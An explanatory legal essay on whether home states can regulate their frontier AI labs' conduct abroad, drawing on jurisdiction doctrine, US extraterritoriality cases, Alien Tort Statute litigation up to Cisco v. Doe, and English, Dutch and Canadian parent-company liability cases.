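# Can a Home State Govern What Its AI Companies Do Abroad?

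## What does it mean for a home state to govern an AI company abroad?

Most of the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models have their headquarters in the United States or China, but people use the models almost everywhere. Lawyers call the country under whose law a company exists, or where it has its headquarters, its *home state*. A *host state* is a country where the company operates or people use its products. When a bank in Nairobi pays for access to a model that a San Francisco company built, the United States is the home state and Kenya is the host state.

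Long before AI, governments dealt with mining companies, banks and arms makers that were based at home and did business abroad. Most of the law that a home state could apply to a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models) grew out of those older cases. To govern a lab's business abroad, a home state needs both legal authority over the conduct and some practical leverage over the company, and it can easily have one without the other.

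### Three powers of a state

According to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, "jurisdiction" covers three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's ability to make its law apply to people and conduct. The US Congress used this power when it extended a ban on workplace discrimination to US citizens working abroad. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the ability to bring people or things before the state's courts. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that American courts lacked this power over a German carmaker sued for wrongs that its foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas, because the carmaker was not "essentially at home" in the place of the suit. Jurisdiction to enforce is the ability to compel compliance or punish disobedience, as when an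 officer of a US court seizes a company's American bank account to pay a judgment.

A state can generally enforce its law only within its own territory. The United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if its courts properly heard the case and its law properly covered the conduct. Its police may not investigate or arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent. An AI company's home state therefore has an advantage over every other government with a complaint against the company. The company's executives and much of its money are usually in the home state's territory, and the home state's courts are the ones where the company is "at home".

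### Grounds for reaching conduct abroad

A state needs a recognised link to conduct before it may make rules for it. The standard American list is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 1987 summary of the law by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Three of its grounds matter most here:

- **Territory:** a state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part inside its borders.
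- **Nationality:** a state may regulate what its nationals do, outside its borders as well as within them.
- **Effects:** a state may regulate conduct elsewhere that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect inside its borders.

States also claim authority over some attacks on their nationals or security, and over a few crimes that any state may punish, such as piracy and genocide.

The institute revised this part of its work in 2018. The new section on effects, reproduced in H2O's online casebook under *Territorial Principle*, mentions only conduct that has a substantial effect, not conduct merely intended to have one. The revision also requires a "genuine connection" between the state and the subject it regulates for every basis of jurisdiction. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that the drafters did not define this further, because some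 territorial links are very weak, such as a dollar payment that clears through an account at an American bank. A government that claimed authority over a foreign lab because some of the lab's traffic crossed the country's cables would face the same doubt.

Jurisdiction based on effects mainly supports the host state, where the harm occurs, and gives a home state little basis for regulating harm abroad. In 1993, for instance, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurance companies because their alleged conspiracy had hurt insurers in the United States. The home state has to rely on territory and nationality instead, so two states will often hold valid authority over the same service at the same time.

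International law has no settled way of choosing between the home state and the host state when both claim authority. The 1987 Restatement told states not to use their authority unreasonably, listed eight factors to weigh, and advised a state to defer where the other's interest was clearly greater. The US Supreme Court later called such case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable", and the 2018 revision treats reasonableness as a guide to reading American statutes, not as a rule of customary international law. Ryngaert agrees that it is not customary law, having found only two decisions, one German and one American, that supported the view that it is. He still thinks broader principles such as non-intervention set some limit. That limit is soft, and a host state that dislikes the home state's rules for a model will probably get further with diplomacy or its own regulators than with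 this body of law.

### A parent company and its foreign subsidiary

A home state can apply its law to a lab that is its national, wherever the lab operates. But that may not cover the whole business, because a multinational company is usually many companies. The law treats each one as a separate person with its own property, debts and nationality, even if another company owns all its shares. If a California parent has an Irish subsidiary, for example, the parent is an American national and the subsidiary is an Irish one.

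International law lets a state assign nationality to a company by its place of incorporation or its principal place of business, as the American Society of International Law notes. The parent is American on either test. The Irish subsidiary is not, at least if its managers run it from Dublin. US regulators have sometimes applied US rules to foreign subsidiaries anyway because their parents were American. Other governments have tolerated this for tax and similar fiscal rules, but they have objected when the United States tried to make subsidiaries in their territory obey American embargoes and export controls (rules that require a government licence to send goods or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses).

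A home state can avoid some disputes about a foreign subsidiary's nationality by regulating the parent, which appoints the subsidiary's directors and, in an AI company, usually supplies the model. Suppose the parent trains a model in California and an Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with European customers. An American rule for whoever sells the service would apply to the Irish subsidiary and lead to a dispute about its nationality. A rule for whoever trains the model would apply to the parent, for work it does in California.

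### The American presumption against extraterritoriality

Congress may have the power to regulate conduct abroad without having used it. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has indicated otherwise. This is a rule for interpreting statutes, and Congress can override it. But most statutes don't specify where they apply, so courts decide many cases using the presumption.

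The modern form of the presumption against extraterritoriality dates from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australians who had bought the bank's shares outside the United States sued it in New York after it wrote down the value of a Florida subsidiary by $2.2 billion. They alleged that executives in Florida had rigged the subsidiary's financial models. For some forty years, lower courts had decided such cases by asking whether enough of the fraud, or enough of its effect, had occurred in the United States. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected that approach as guesswork about what Congress would have wanted. He held that the securities statute did not apply abroad because it gave no sign that it did. The plaintiffs argued that they were asking to apply it only domestically, since the deception took place in Florida. Scalia replied that the presumption would be a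 "craven watchdog" if it retreated whenever some domestic activity was involved. The statute's focus was on purchases and sales of securities, and these had happened abroad.

Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *RJR Nabisco Inc v European Community* (2016) turned this reasoning into a test with two steps:

1. The court asks whether the statute gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. Express words are not essential, and context can count. If the indication is there, the statute reaches as far as Congress provided and the inquiry ends.
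2. If it is not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the thing Congress was concerned with, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If so, the case is a permissible domestic one, whatever else happened overseas. If not, the claim fails, whatever else happened at home.

The presumption holds even where American law would not clash with any foreign law.

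The case shows how much a law's reach abroad depends on its wording. The European Community sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, alleging a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The justices agreed that RICO's criminal provisions reach abroad as far as the underlying crimes do, and some of those crimes, including money laundering, expressly cover conduct outside the country. They split four to three on the right to sue for damages. The majority found no sign that this right extended abroad, and required the plaintiff to prove an injury inside the United States. The same act could therefore be a crime under American law even though its foreign victims had no American remedy.

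The U.S. Supreme Court made the second step stricter in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). An American maker of remote controls had won about $96 million from foreign companies that put its trademarks on their products, mostly for sales abroad. The Court vacated the award. Five justices held that the infringing conduct must occur in the United States, even when the problem the statute addresses, such as confusion among American buyers, arises there. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) criticises this requirement because it can exclude cases Congress meant to cover when its real concern was a harmful effect.

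*Abitron* is less of an obstacle than it looks for a home state that wants to restrain its own labs, because the labs' conduct is largely domestic. The part of *RJR Nabisco* on damages is a greater obstacle. If a court decides that the focus of an AI statute is the injury, a person hurt in Kenya has no claim under it, even if every decision that led to the injury was made in California.

### Conduct at home with effects abroad

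Many rules change what happens in other countries without regulating anything there. Global NAPs' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish direct extraterritorial legislation, such as a criminal law that applies to a country's nationals wherever they offend, from domestic measures with extraterritorial implications, such as a duty on a parent company to report on its operations worldwide.

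Rules on training a model in the home state, or on running it on servers there, are domestic measures. A law that required a lab to test a model before release, or to make it refuse certain requests, would regulate work done in the lab's own offices, even though it would also affect a user in Nairobi. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that well-designed British law can shape what happens abroad without necessarily raising the hard questions of extraterritoriality.

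American case law supports the distinction. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp.* (2018), a company shipped components from the United States to customers who assembled them abroad into a copy of a patented system for surveying the sea floor. The patent owner sought the profits it had lost overseas. The Court allowed the award because the statute targeted the domestic act of supplying components from the United States, and it called the foreign losses "merely incidental". An AI statute that targeted the act of supplying a model from the home state would therefore start from a fairly strong legal position.

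### How a model reaches users abroad

Where the model runs determines how far that position extends. During training, a model learns a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. Models reach foreign users in four ways.

| Route | How it works | Who keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from home | The user's request travels to a server in the home state and the answer travels back | The developer, which can alter the model or close the account |
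| Hosting in a foreign data centre | The developer or its cloud partner runs the model on machines in another country | The developer and its partner, as long as the host state leaves the machines alone |
| Weights installed for a customer | The customer runs a copy on its own machines | The customer, subject to its contract and any technical locks |
| Open weights | The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Whoever has a copy; the developer cannot recall it |

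When a company serves users abroad from data centres at home, the home state can base its authority on both territory and nationality. If the model runs in a foreign data centre, its answers are no longer produced on the home state's territory, and if a foreign subsidiary runs the service, the nationality link can also be disputed. Once a customer or the public has the model's weights, the home state's clearest authority is over the company's decision to hand them over.

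A dispute about Windows suggests how courts might treat copies of a model's weights made abroad. Microsoft sent foreign computer makers a master version of the program, on disk or by encrypted transmission, and they copied it onto machines they built abroad. AT&T claimed that the program infringed its patent on speech software. The Supreme Court ruled for Microsoft in 2007, with only Justice Stevens dissenting. The Congressional Research Service's *Exporting Software and the Extraterritorial Reach of U.S. Patent Law* (2007) recounts the Court's reasoning that Microsoft had not "supplied" from the United States the copies that other companies made overseas. Justice Ginsburg conceded that this left a loophole for software makers and invited Congress to consider closing it. Patent law does not govern AI safety, but weights are also a file that anyone can copy easily. Under a statute with similar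 wording, a court might count the file that left the country but not the copies made from it, so legislators who want to cover those copies should say so in the statute.

### What a state may want to govern

"Governing a model abroad" can mean at least three things. A state may want to control *access*, meaning which people, companies and countries can use the model. Export controls, including the order the United States issued against Anthropic in June 2026, work on access. A state may also want to control the model's *behaviour*, meaning what it will do or refuse to do for anyone who asks. Or it may want to control *use*, meaning what people do with the model once they have it.

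Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should place most duties on the large companies that develop the models, rather than mainly targeting the models or their uses. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. Regulating companies also suits a home state, because companies have a nationality, while models have none and most of their users abroad are foreign nationals.

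Each legal tool can be tested by whether the law reaches the conduct, whether the state can detect it, and whether the state can compel a change. Suppose a foreign police force uses an American model to track journalists. If the force uses the model through the lab's servers in California, American law can reach the service, the lab may hold records of the requests, and a regulator can order the lab to close the account. If the lab has installed the weights on the force's own machines, the law can still reach the sale, but the force now holds the evidence, and an order to the lab can at most cut off updates and support. With open weights, the home state may never learn which model the force is running. Caputo and colleagues add that the harms of open-weight models are harder to trace to the company that released them, so even a state that did find out might have nobody at home to hold responsible.

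## What did suits under the Alien Tort Statute achieve?

Between 1980 and 2026, foreigners could sometimes sue in American courts over torture, forced labour and killings in other countries. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, one sentence of a 1789 law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Tort Statute (ATS)* (2018) quotes a description of the statute as "unknown to any other legal system in the world". Foreigners first sued individual torturers, and later the companies that had allegedly helped them. The Supreme Court ended nearly all such suits in June 2026, in a case about surveillance technology that an American company had allegedly built for China.

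### From diplomats to oil companies

The statute lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil suit for a tort (a wrong that entitles the victim to compensation) that violates international law or an American treaty. Its original purpose was diplomatic. In the 1780s someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. The French minister threatened to leave the country. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the national government then had no court for such complaints. Congress set up federal courts in 1789 and gave them this power.

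For almost two centuries, hardly anyone used the Alien Tort Statute. Hathaway, in *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe and Cargill, Inc. v. Doe*, counts fewer than two dozen published opinions before 1980. That year, a federal appeals court in New York decided *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala*. A dissident and his daughter had sued a former police official, then living in New York, for torturing the dissident's seventeen-year-old son to death. Everyone involved was Paraguayan, and the crime had happened in Paraguay. The court let the suit proceed anyway because international law by then clearly forbade torture by officials, and the family won a judgment of about $10 million.

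Lawyers then turned to companies. Foreign governments have immunity from most suits in American courts, and their soldiers rarely have money there, but multinationals usually have assets and an office in the country. In *Doe v. Unocal*, villagers from Myanmar alleged that soldiers guarding a gas pipeline for Unocal, a Californian oil company, had committed murder and rape and forced them to work. They argued that Unocal had aided and abetted the army by knowingly giving it substantial help. Three appeals judges ruled in 2002 that a jury could hear the claim. A larger panel of the same court agreed to reconsider, but Unocal settled on undisclosed terms in 2005, before that panel ruled.

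### Four decisions that narrowed the statute

A court can have jurisdiction over a kind of case without anyone having a right to bring it. Lawyers call the right to sue for a particular wrong a *cause of action*, and the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 does not mention one. The Supreme Court first addressed this in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Mexicans working for American drug agents had seized a Mexican doctor, held him overnight and flown him to Texas, where federal officers arrested him. After his acquittal in Los Angeles, he sued one of his Mexican captors for arbitrary detention.

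The justices rejected the doctor's claim but left room for some other suits under the statute. They reasoned that the Congress of 1789 had expected judges to hear at least the three main offences against international law listed by the English jurist William Blackstone: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage, and infringing the rights of ambassadors. Judges could also recognise a modern claim if it rested on a norm about as definite and widely accepted as those, and if they found it prudent to create the claim when Congress had not acted. The Court found that detaining the doctor for less than a day broke no norm that definite. It observed that a ruling in his favour would have let people sue in America over any unlawful arrest anywhere in the world.

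In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell, then a Dutch and British company, of playing a part in what *Corporate Human Rights Accountability* describes as the Nigerian military's brutal suppression of Ogoni protests against oil pollution. The US Supreme Court applied the presumption against extraterritoriality to the statute, and the suit failed because all the relevant conduct had taken place abroad. New filings fell steeply after this decision.

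Five years later, in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the Court ruled out suits against foreign companies altogether. Victims of terrorism in the Middle East had accused a Jordanian bank of handling money for the groups that attacked them, and Jordan objected to the suit. A majority held that judges should not extend the statute to foreign corporations, because Congress had passed it to avoid diplomatic friction, which suits like this one caused. American companies could still be sued. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that if an American and a Chinese company both sold network equipment to the same abusive government, victims could sue only the American one.

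In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), the plaintiffs said traffickers had taken them as children from Mali to Côte d'Ivoire and enslaved them on cocoa farms. They sued two American companies that bought the cocoa, citing decisions made at the companies' American offices. The Supreme Court held that general corporate activity at home, such as decision-making, did not make the case domestic. After *Nestlé*, plaintiffs needed an American company that had done something much more specific on American soil, and the people suing Cisco said they had found one.

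### Cisco v. Doe

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999. Falun Gong members alleged that Cisco, a Californian maker of network equipment, had helped build the "Golden Shield", a national system for tracking them online. No court has tested these allegations, because the case never reached trial. According to the complaint, which Justice Sotomayor summarises in her dissent, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, so the Communist Party invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco allegedly promised in its marketing material in China to help with the campaign against Falun Gong, and called members "viruses" in its internal files.

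Cisco allegedly won design work in 2001. The plaintiffs said that its engineers in the United States built tools that recognised patterns in Falun Gong members' internet use, identified individual users and monitored them in real time. Engineers in San José allegedly maintained and expanded the system later, and Cisco added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. Police allegedly used the results to find members. The plaintiffs also said that, during sessions meant to force them to renounce their beliefs, officials threatened relatives whom the system had identified.

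The plaintiffs sued in 2011. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it in 2023. The Supreme Court heard argument in April 2026 and decided the case on 23 June. After fifteen years, the two sides were still arguing about whether the complaint stated a valid claim.

The Court had agreed to decide whether a company could be liable for aiding and abetting under the statute. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, went much further and held that judges may not create any new cause of action for violations of international law. That ruled out a claim for torture itself, and therefore also a claim for aiding and abetting torture.

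Barrett gave two reasons. First, these suits nearly always touch foreign policy, since even a case against an American company requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. Second, creating rights to sue is a job for Congress, which has the constitutional power to "define and punish" offences against international law. Since *Sosa*, the Court has told judges not to recognise a new claim if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it. Barrett found that such a reason would exist in every case under the statute, so she called the narrow class of new claims that *Sosa* had allowed for "a null set".

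Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissented, arguing that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. If judges may hear a claim for piracy, which the statute does not mention either, it is hard to see why they may not hear one for torture or genocide. Sotomayor cited a 1792 opinion by Thomas Jefferson, which said foreigners could sue under the statute when Americans had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti. Those raids involved no pirates, ambassadors or promises of safe passage. Barrett answered that lawyers in 1789 thought judges *found* such claims in existing law, whereas judges now know that they make them. That explains how the old claims arose better than it explains why they should survive when judges may not add comparable ones. Her argument about Congress is stronger and doesn't depend on this history.

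The case also concerned the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. In that act Congress did write a cause of action, against an "individual" who, acting under a foreign state's authority, "subjects" someone to torture or an unlawful killing. Because "individual" excludes companies, one plaintiff, an American citizen, had used the act to sue two Cisco executives. The Court held that subjecting a person to torture means causing it, and that someone who merely assists is at least one step removed. It added that Congress usually mentions aiding and abetting when it wants a law to cover it.

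Eight justices agreed that this claim failed, though two of them, Jackson and Kagan, rejected any suggestion that Congress must use those exact words. Sotomayor, the only dissenter, argued that a person who knowingly delivers a prisoner to a torturer, or equips the torture chamber, has subjected the prisoner to torture. She pointed out that the act already covers commanders who fail to stop their subordinates, and even the majority accepts that it covers someone who orders torture.

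### Claims that survive

The Court left Blackstone's three offences alone, but they are of little use to modern victims. Before *Cisco*, three Iraqis had won a verdict against the military contractor CACI over their treatment in Abu Ghraib prison. After *Cisco*, they argued that their claims resembled piracy because CACI had pursued profit through cruelty in a place beyond any foreign sovereign's control. The Fourth Circuit ordered the case dismissed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). Judge Quattlebaum wrote separately that piracy means robbery on the high seas and that "workarounds are foreclosed".

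Victims can still sue under other laws. A foreigner can use the 1991 act to sue a person who tortures or orders torture. Companies can still be sued under the federal trafficking statute. Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026) note in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* that this statute has an express provision on aiding and abetting. It covers trafficking and forced labour, so it could help someone in the position of the Nestlé plaintiffs, but it would not usually help a dissident whom the police had used an American product to find. Victims may also bring ordinary tort claims under state or foreign law.

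The Cisco plaintiffs argue that the Alien Tort Statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over their ordinary tort claims under California law, for assault, battery and false imprisonment, because the Supreme Court abolished only the causes of action that federal judges had created. Cisco replies that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such claims on this basis, and that the plaintiffs raised this argument too late. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author supported the plaintiffs in a brief, describes their reading as obvious from the statute's text. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled a week later.

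### What the plaintiffs won

Christopher Ewell, Oona Hathaway and Ellen Nohle compiled every suit under the statute that had led to a published opinion by June 2021. Their summary, the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?* (2022), gives these totals for suits against all kinds of defendant:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Separate lines of cases | 300 |
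| Judgments for the plaintiffs | 52 |
| Money judgments that no court later overturned | 25 |
| Awards that plaintiffs appear to have collected, all only in part | 6 |
| Settlements before a judgment on the merits | 33 |

The Filártigas are among those who never collected.

Companies rarely lost in court but sometimes paid to end a case. More than half of the 33 settlements came from suits against corporations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce counts over 200 corporate suits, which would mean roughly one in ten ended in a known settlement. Oxfam America and seven academics (2026) object in a brief that this count includes duplicates, suits against governments and old commercial disputes. If so, the true share is higher. Some settlements ran to millions of dollars. In 2009, Shell paid $15.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to end a suit over the execution of the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and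 other Ogoni activists.

Corporate defendants seldom faced a jury. View from LL2's *Alien Tort Statute Cases Resulting in Plaintiff Victories* (2009) counted only two judgments against corporations, one of them by default. The largest recent victory was against CACI, a Virginia company that the US government had hired to supply interrogators at Abu Ghraib. The plaintiffs were a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them, their suit began in 2008 and survived more than twenty motions to dismiss. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and cruel treatment and awarded the men $42 million, or $14 million each.

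The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. On 28 August, because of *Cisco*, it withdrew that opinion, reversed the judgment and told the trial court to dismiss the case. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so it does not itself stop the men from bringing a different claim, but they have lost their award. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) notes that their case had survived every earlier narrowing of the statute.

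Plaintiffs wanted more than money. In interviews with Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle, participants spoke more about telling the truth, exposing wrongdoers and regaining some dignity. Those are real benefits, but a home state that wants to change how its companies behave needs evidence that the suits changed corporate behavior.

### Did the suits change how companies behaved?

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Simon Johnson, who joined Oxfam America's brief with other academics, argue that the threat of a suit works where other pressure fails. Damages awarded by a foreign court will not stop a government that tortures for political reasons, but a company that sells it equipment cares about money and often knows how the equipment is used. If the government has no other good supplier, the company can insist on a contract that forbids abuse, and the threat of a suit gives it a reason to do so.

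Business groups predicted that the suits would instead drive American companies out of poor countries. An often-cited 2003 estimate was that $55 billion of foreign investment was at risk. The economists reply that no study has found such a loss, and that Cisco stayed in China through fifteen years of litigation. Cisco's example is awkward for both sides, because the suit did not drive the company out and there is no sign that it changed the company's sales practices.

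The business side's main example of harm from these suits is Talisman, a Canadian oil company. It sold its stake in Sudan soon after victims of the Sudanese government sued it, and Chinese companies came to dominate the market. Talisman later won in court. Oxfam America points out that the company was also facing a Canadian government investigation, American measures against Sudan and a campaign that had led large investors to sell its shares. It is not known how much the suit contributed to Talisman's decision to sell.

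A study by Darin Christensen and David Hausman offers firmer evidence. It found that foreign mining and oil companies' share prices gained more than American ones' after *Kiobel*, which protected foreign firms more. The Chamber cites this as proof of a competitive disadvantage. The finding also suggests that investors saw the suits as a cost to companies, which a law must impose to deter them. Share prices can't show whether any company treated people better as a result. The suits probably deterred some abuse, especially in the years between *Unocal* and *Kiobel*, but the record does not show how much.

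The evidence on whether these suits harm diplomacy is also mixed. An appeals judge warned in 2023 that to hold Cisco liable, a court would have to find that China's Communist Party and its Ministry of Public Security had broken international law. The US government supported Cisco. But Congress and the executive branch had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years, and China filed no objection in the case, though it had objected in an earlier one. The Philippines and Papua New Guinea had urged American courts to hear suits about abuses in their countries. *Cisco's Real Stakes*, a Transnational Litigation Blog post by a former State Department Legal Adviser, calls the warnings about foreign policy "vastly overblown". This history supports judging each case separately, as the dissenters wanted, more than it supports a total ban.

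Whether Congress or the courts should decide which suits to allow is a separate question. Congress showed in 1991 that it could create a right to sue over torture, and it limited that right to suits against individuals. The dissenters reply that Congress left *Sosa* in place for 22 years, although the Court had invited it to step in. Pate (2025), in *Aberration of Accountability*, likewise accuses the Court of cutting back a remedy that Congress had enacted. Either way, companies now have less reason to settle, and White & Case, in *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), expects settlements to decline.

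### Selling a general-purpose tool to an abusive government

Before the decision, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that companies selling cloud services, data analysis or network equipment would face almost limitless liability, since a government can misuse nearly any of them. That fear is reasonable for a company that sells a standard product and learns later what the buyer did with it. But the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had designed features to find members of one religious group and had advertised them for that purpose. The Court did not have to distinguish between the two situations, so a company that knowingly adapts a product for persecution is now as safe from liability under the Alien Tort Statute as one that sells a standard product.

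Suppose a lab's engineers in California adapt a language model to pick out members of a banned religion from intercepted messages, and a foreign police force tortures the people the model identifies. The victims have no claim against the lab under the 1789 statute. They also have no claim against its executives under the 1991 act, unless an executive did something closer to ordering the torture. Export licensing would not necessarily have stopped such a sale. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group that supported Cisco, stressed that the company's sales to Chinese police were lawful under Commerce Department rules.

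Congress still has ample authority to regulate the lab's conduct, because the company is American and the work happened in California. It would have to explicitly create a right to sue, include liability for aiding and abetting, and specify whether the law applies when the injury happens abroad, because courts will no longer supply these terms if a statute omits them.

It would also have to decide what a supplier must have intended or known to be liable. Appeals courts disagreed about this under the old statute. The court that ruled for Talisman required that the supplier intend to help the abuse, while the Ninth Circuit in *Cisco* thought knowledge was enough. A lab that sells general access to a model would rarely have that intent. Under a knowledge test, it could become liable if it kept a customer's account open after receiving credible reports of torture.

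## When does a parent company answer for harm abroad?

The Nigerians who sued Shell in *Kiobel* lost because American courts would not apply the Alien Tort Statute abroad. Other Nigerians sued the company in The Hague and London for negligence, the ordinary law that compensates people harmed by someone else's carelessness. They did not have to prove a violation of international law, but they had to show that Shell's parent company owed them a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming particular people.

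Owning the company that did the damage is not enough to give a parent this duty, because judges hardly ever disregard the legal separation between the two. Claimants therefore argue that the parent was itself careless in helping to run the mine or pipeline.

### A brick loader in Uxbridge

In the leading case, *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld a £120,000 judgment against Cape, a British asbestos company, for harm to a subsidiary's employee. David Chandler loaded bricks for the subsidiary in west London between 1959 and 1962, and dust blew across the yard from an asbestos factory with open sides. In 2007 he learned that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed and had left no insurance for the disease, so he sued the parent and won in 2011.

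Lady Justice Arden insisted that she was not ignoring the subsidiary's separate existence. Cape's own medical and scientific staff had dealt with asbestos risks across the group, and Cape knew about the dust. She held that a parent may be responsible for the safety of a subsidiary's workers in a case with these features:

- The two companies' businesses are the same in the relevant respect.
- The parent knows, or should know, more about safety in the industry.
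- The parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe.
- The parent should foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them.

Holly notes in *Zambian farmers can take Vedanta to court over water pollution* that the people who later sued Vedanta, Shell and Unilever in London all based their cases on *Chandler*. That case concerned an employee in England, so they had to extend it a long way to cover villagers living near a mine or a pipeline in Africa.

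### The Vedanta test

In 2015, 1,826 Zambians sued Vedanta, an English company, and its Zambian subsidiary, which ran the Nchanga copper mine. According to *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), they alleged that toxic discharges from the mine had damaged their health and farming since 2005. The UK Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead in April 2019.

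Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, treated Arden's four features as examples and set a broader test. A parent's duty depends on how far and in what way it used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the activity that caused the harm. Owning the shares gives a parent that opportunity, but a parent that never uses it owes the neighbours no duty.

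The court rejected Vedanta's argument that a parent could not incur a duty just by writing policies for the whole group. Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* lists three ways a parent might become liable: it issues group guidelines that contain systemic errors, it takes steps to make its subsidiaries carry out its policies, or it claims to supervise them but does not. Vedanta had published material in which it took responsibility for environmental standards at its mines, and this weighed heavily against it.

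An awkward side effect of the rule is that a parent that publishes nothing and supervises nobody is less likely to be held liable than one that tries to run a safety programme and does it poorly.

Some 42,500 people from the Niger Delta had begun a similar suit against Shell in 2015, over leaks from pipelines that its Nigerian subsidiary operated. Two lower courts dismissed the claim against the parent company, but the UK Supreme Court restored it in *Okpabi v Shell* in February 2021. 39 Essex Chambers' *Liability of parent companies* explains that the lower courts had wrongly held a "mini-trial" on a mass of written evidence instead of asking only whether the claim had a real prospect of success. Leigh Day's *Supreme Court clarifies parent company liability principles in claims by Nigerian communities*, a briefing by the claimants' solicitors, stresses that such claimants cannot see a company's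 internal documents at that stage. The few Shell documents that had emerged described a group whose business lines ran across its separate companies, with authority delegated from the top.

The court also said that control of the subsidiary is only a starting point. Liability depends on the parent's part in the activity that caused the damage. A parent may control a subsidiary in general but leave its pipelines to local managers, or it may help manage the pipelines while controlling little else.

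Neither ruling found anyone liable. Vedanta settled in January 2021 for an undisclosed sum, without admitting liability. In the Shell case, the High Court gave preliminary rulings on Nigerian law in June 2025, ten years after the suit began. The full trial is planned for 2027.

### Judgments in The Hague and Ottawa

Four Nigerian farmers and the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie did get a decision on liability, after suing Shell in the Netherlands in 2008 over spills in three villages. In January 2021 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered Shell's Nigerian subsidiary, but not the parent, to compensate farmers for spills in two of them. Applying Nigerian law and drawing on *Vedanta*, the court did find that the parent had a duty of care over one matter in which it had involved itself, a pipeline's lack of a leak detection system, and it ordered Shell to install one. In December 2022 Shell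 agreed to pay €15 million to the communities, again without admitting liability.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *Nevsun v Araya* (2020). In 2014, Eritreans who said their government had forced them to work at a gold mine sued Nevsun, the mine's Canadian majority owner. They based part of their claim directly on international law's bans on slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity. By five votes to four, the judges refused to strike out that part, because it was not clearly bound to fail. This left open in Canada the kind of claim that the US Supreme Court ruled out six years later in *Cisco*. Nevsun settled in 2020 for an undisclosed sum, so no Canadian court has decided whether such a claim can succeed at trial.

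### BHP and the Mariana dam

The Fundão dam near Mariana, in south-eastern Brazil, held waste from an iron ore mine. It collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing 19 people and polluting the River Doce for more than 600 kilometres, down to the Atlantic. The Brazilian company Vale and a Brazilian subsidiary of the mining group BHP each owned half of Samarco, the company that owned the dam. At the time, BHP had parent companies in both Britain and Australia.

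Brazilian victims of the Mariana dam disaster sued BHP in England in 2018. A judge struck out the claims in 2020, the Court of Appeal revived them in 2022, and by the time of the trial there were over 600,000 claimants. Macfarlanes' *BHP liable in landmark £36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster* (2025) calls the result the first full English trial judgment on whether related companies can be liable for damage that occurs overseas while their joint ventures are in charge.

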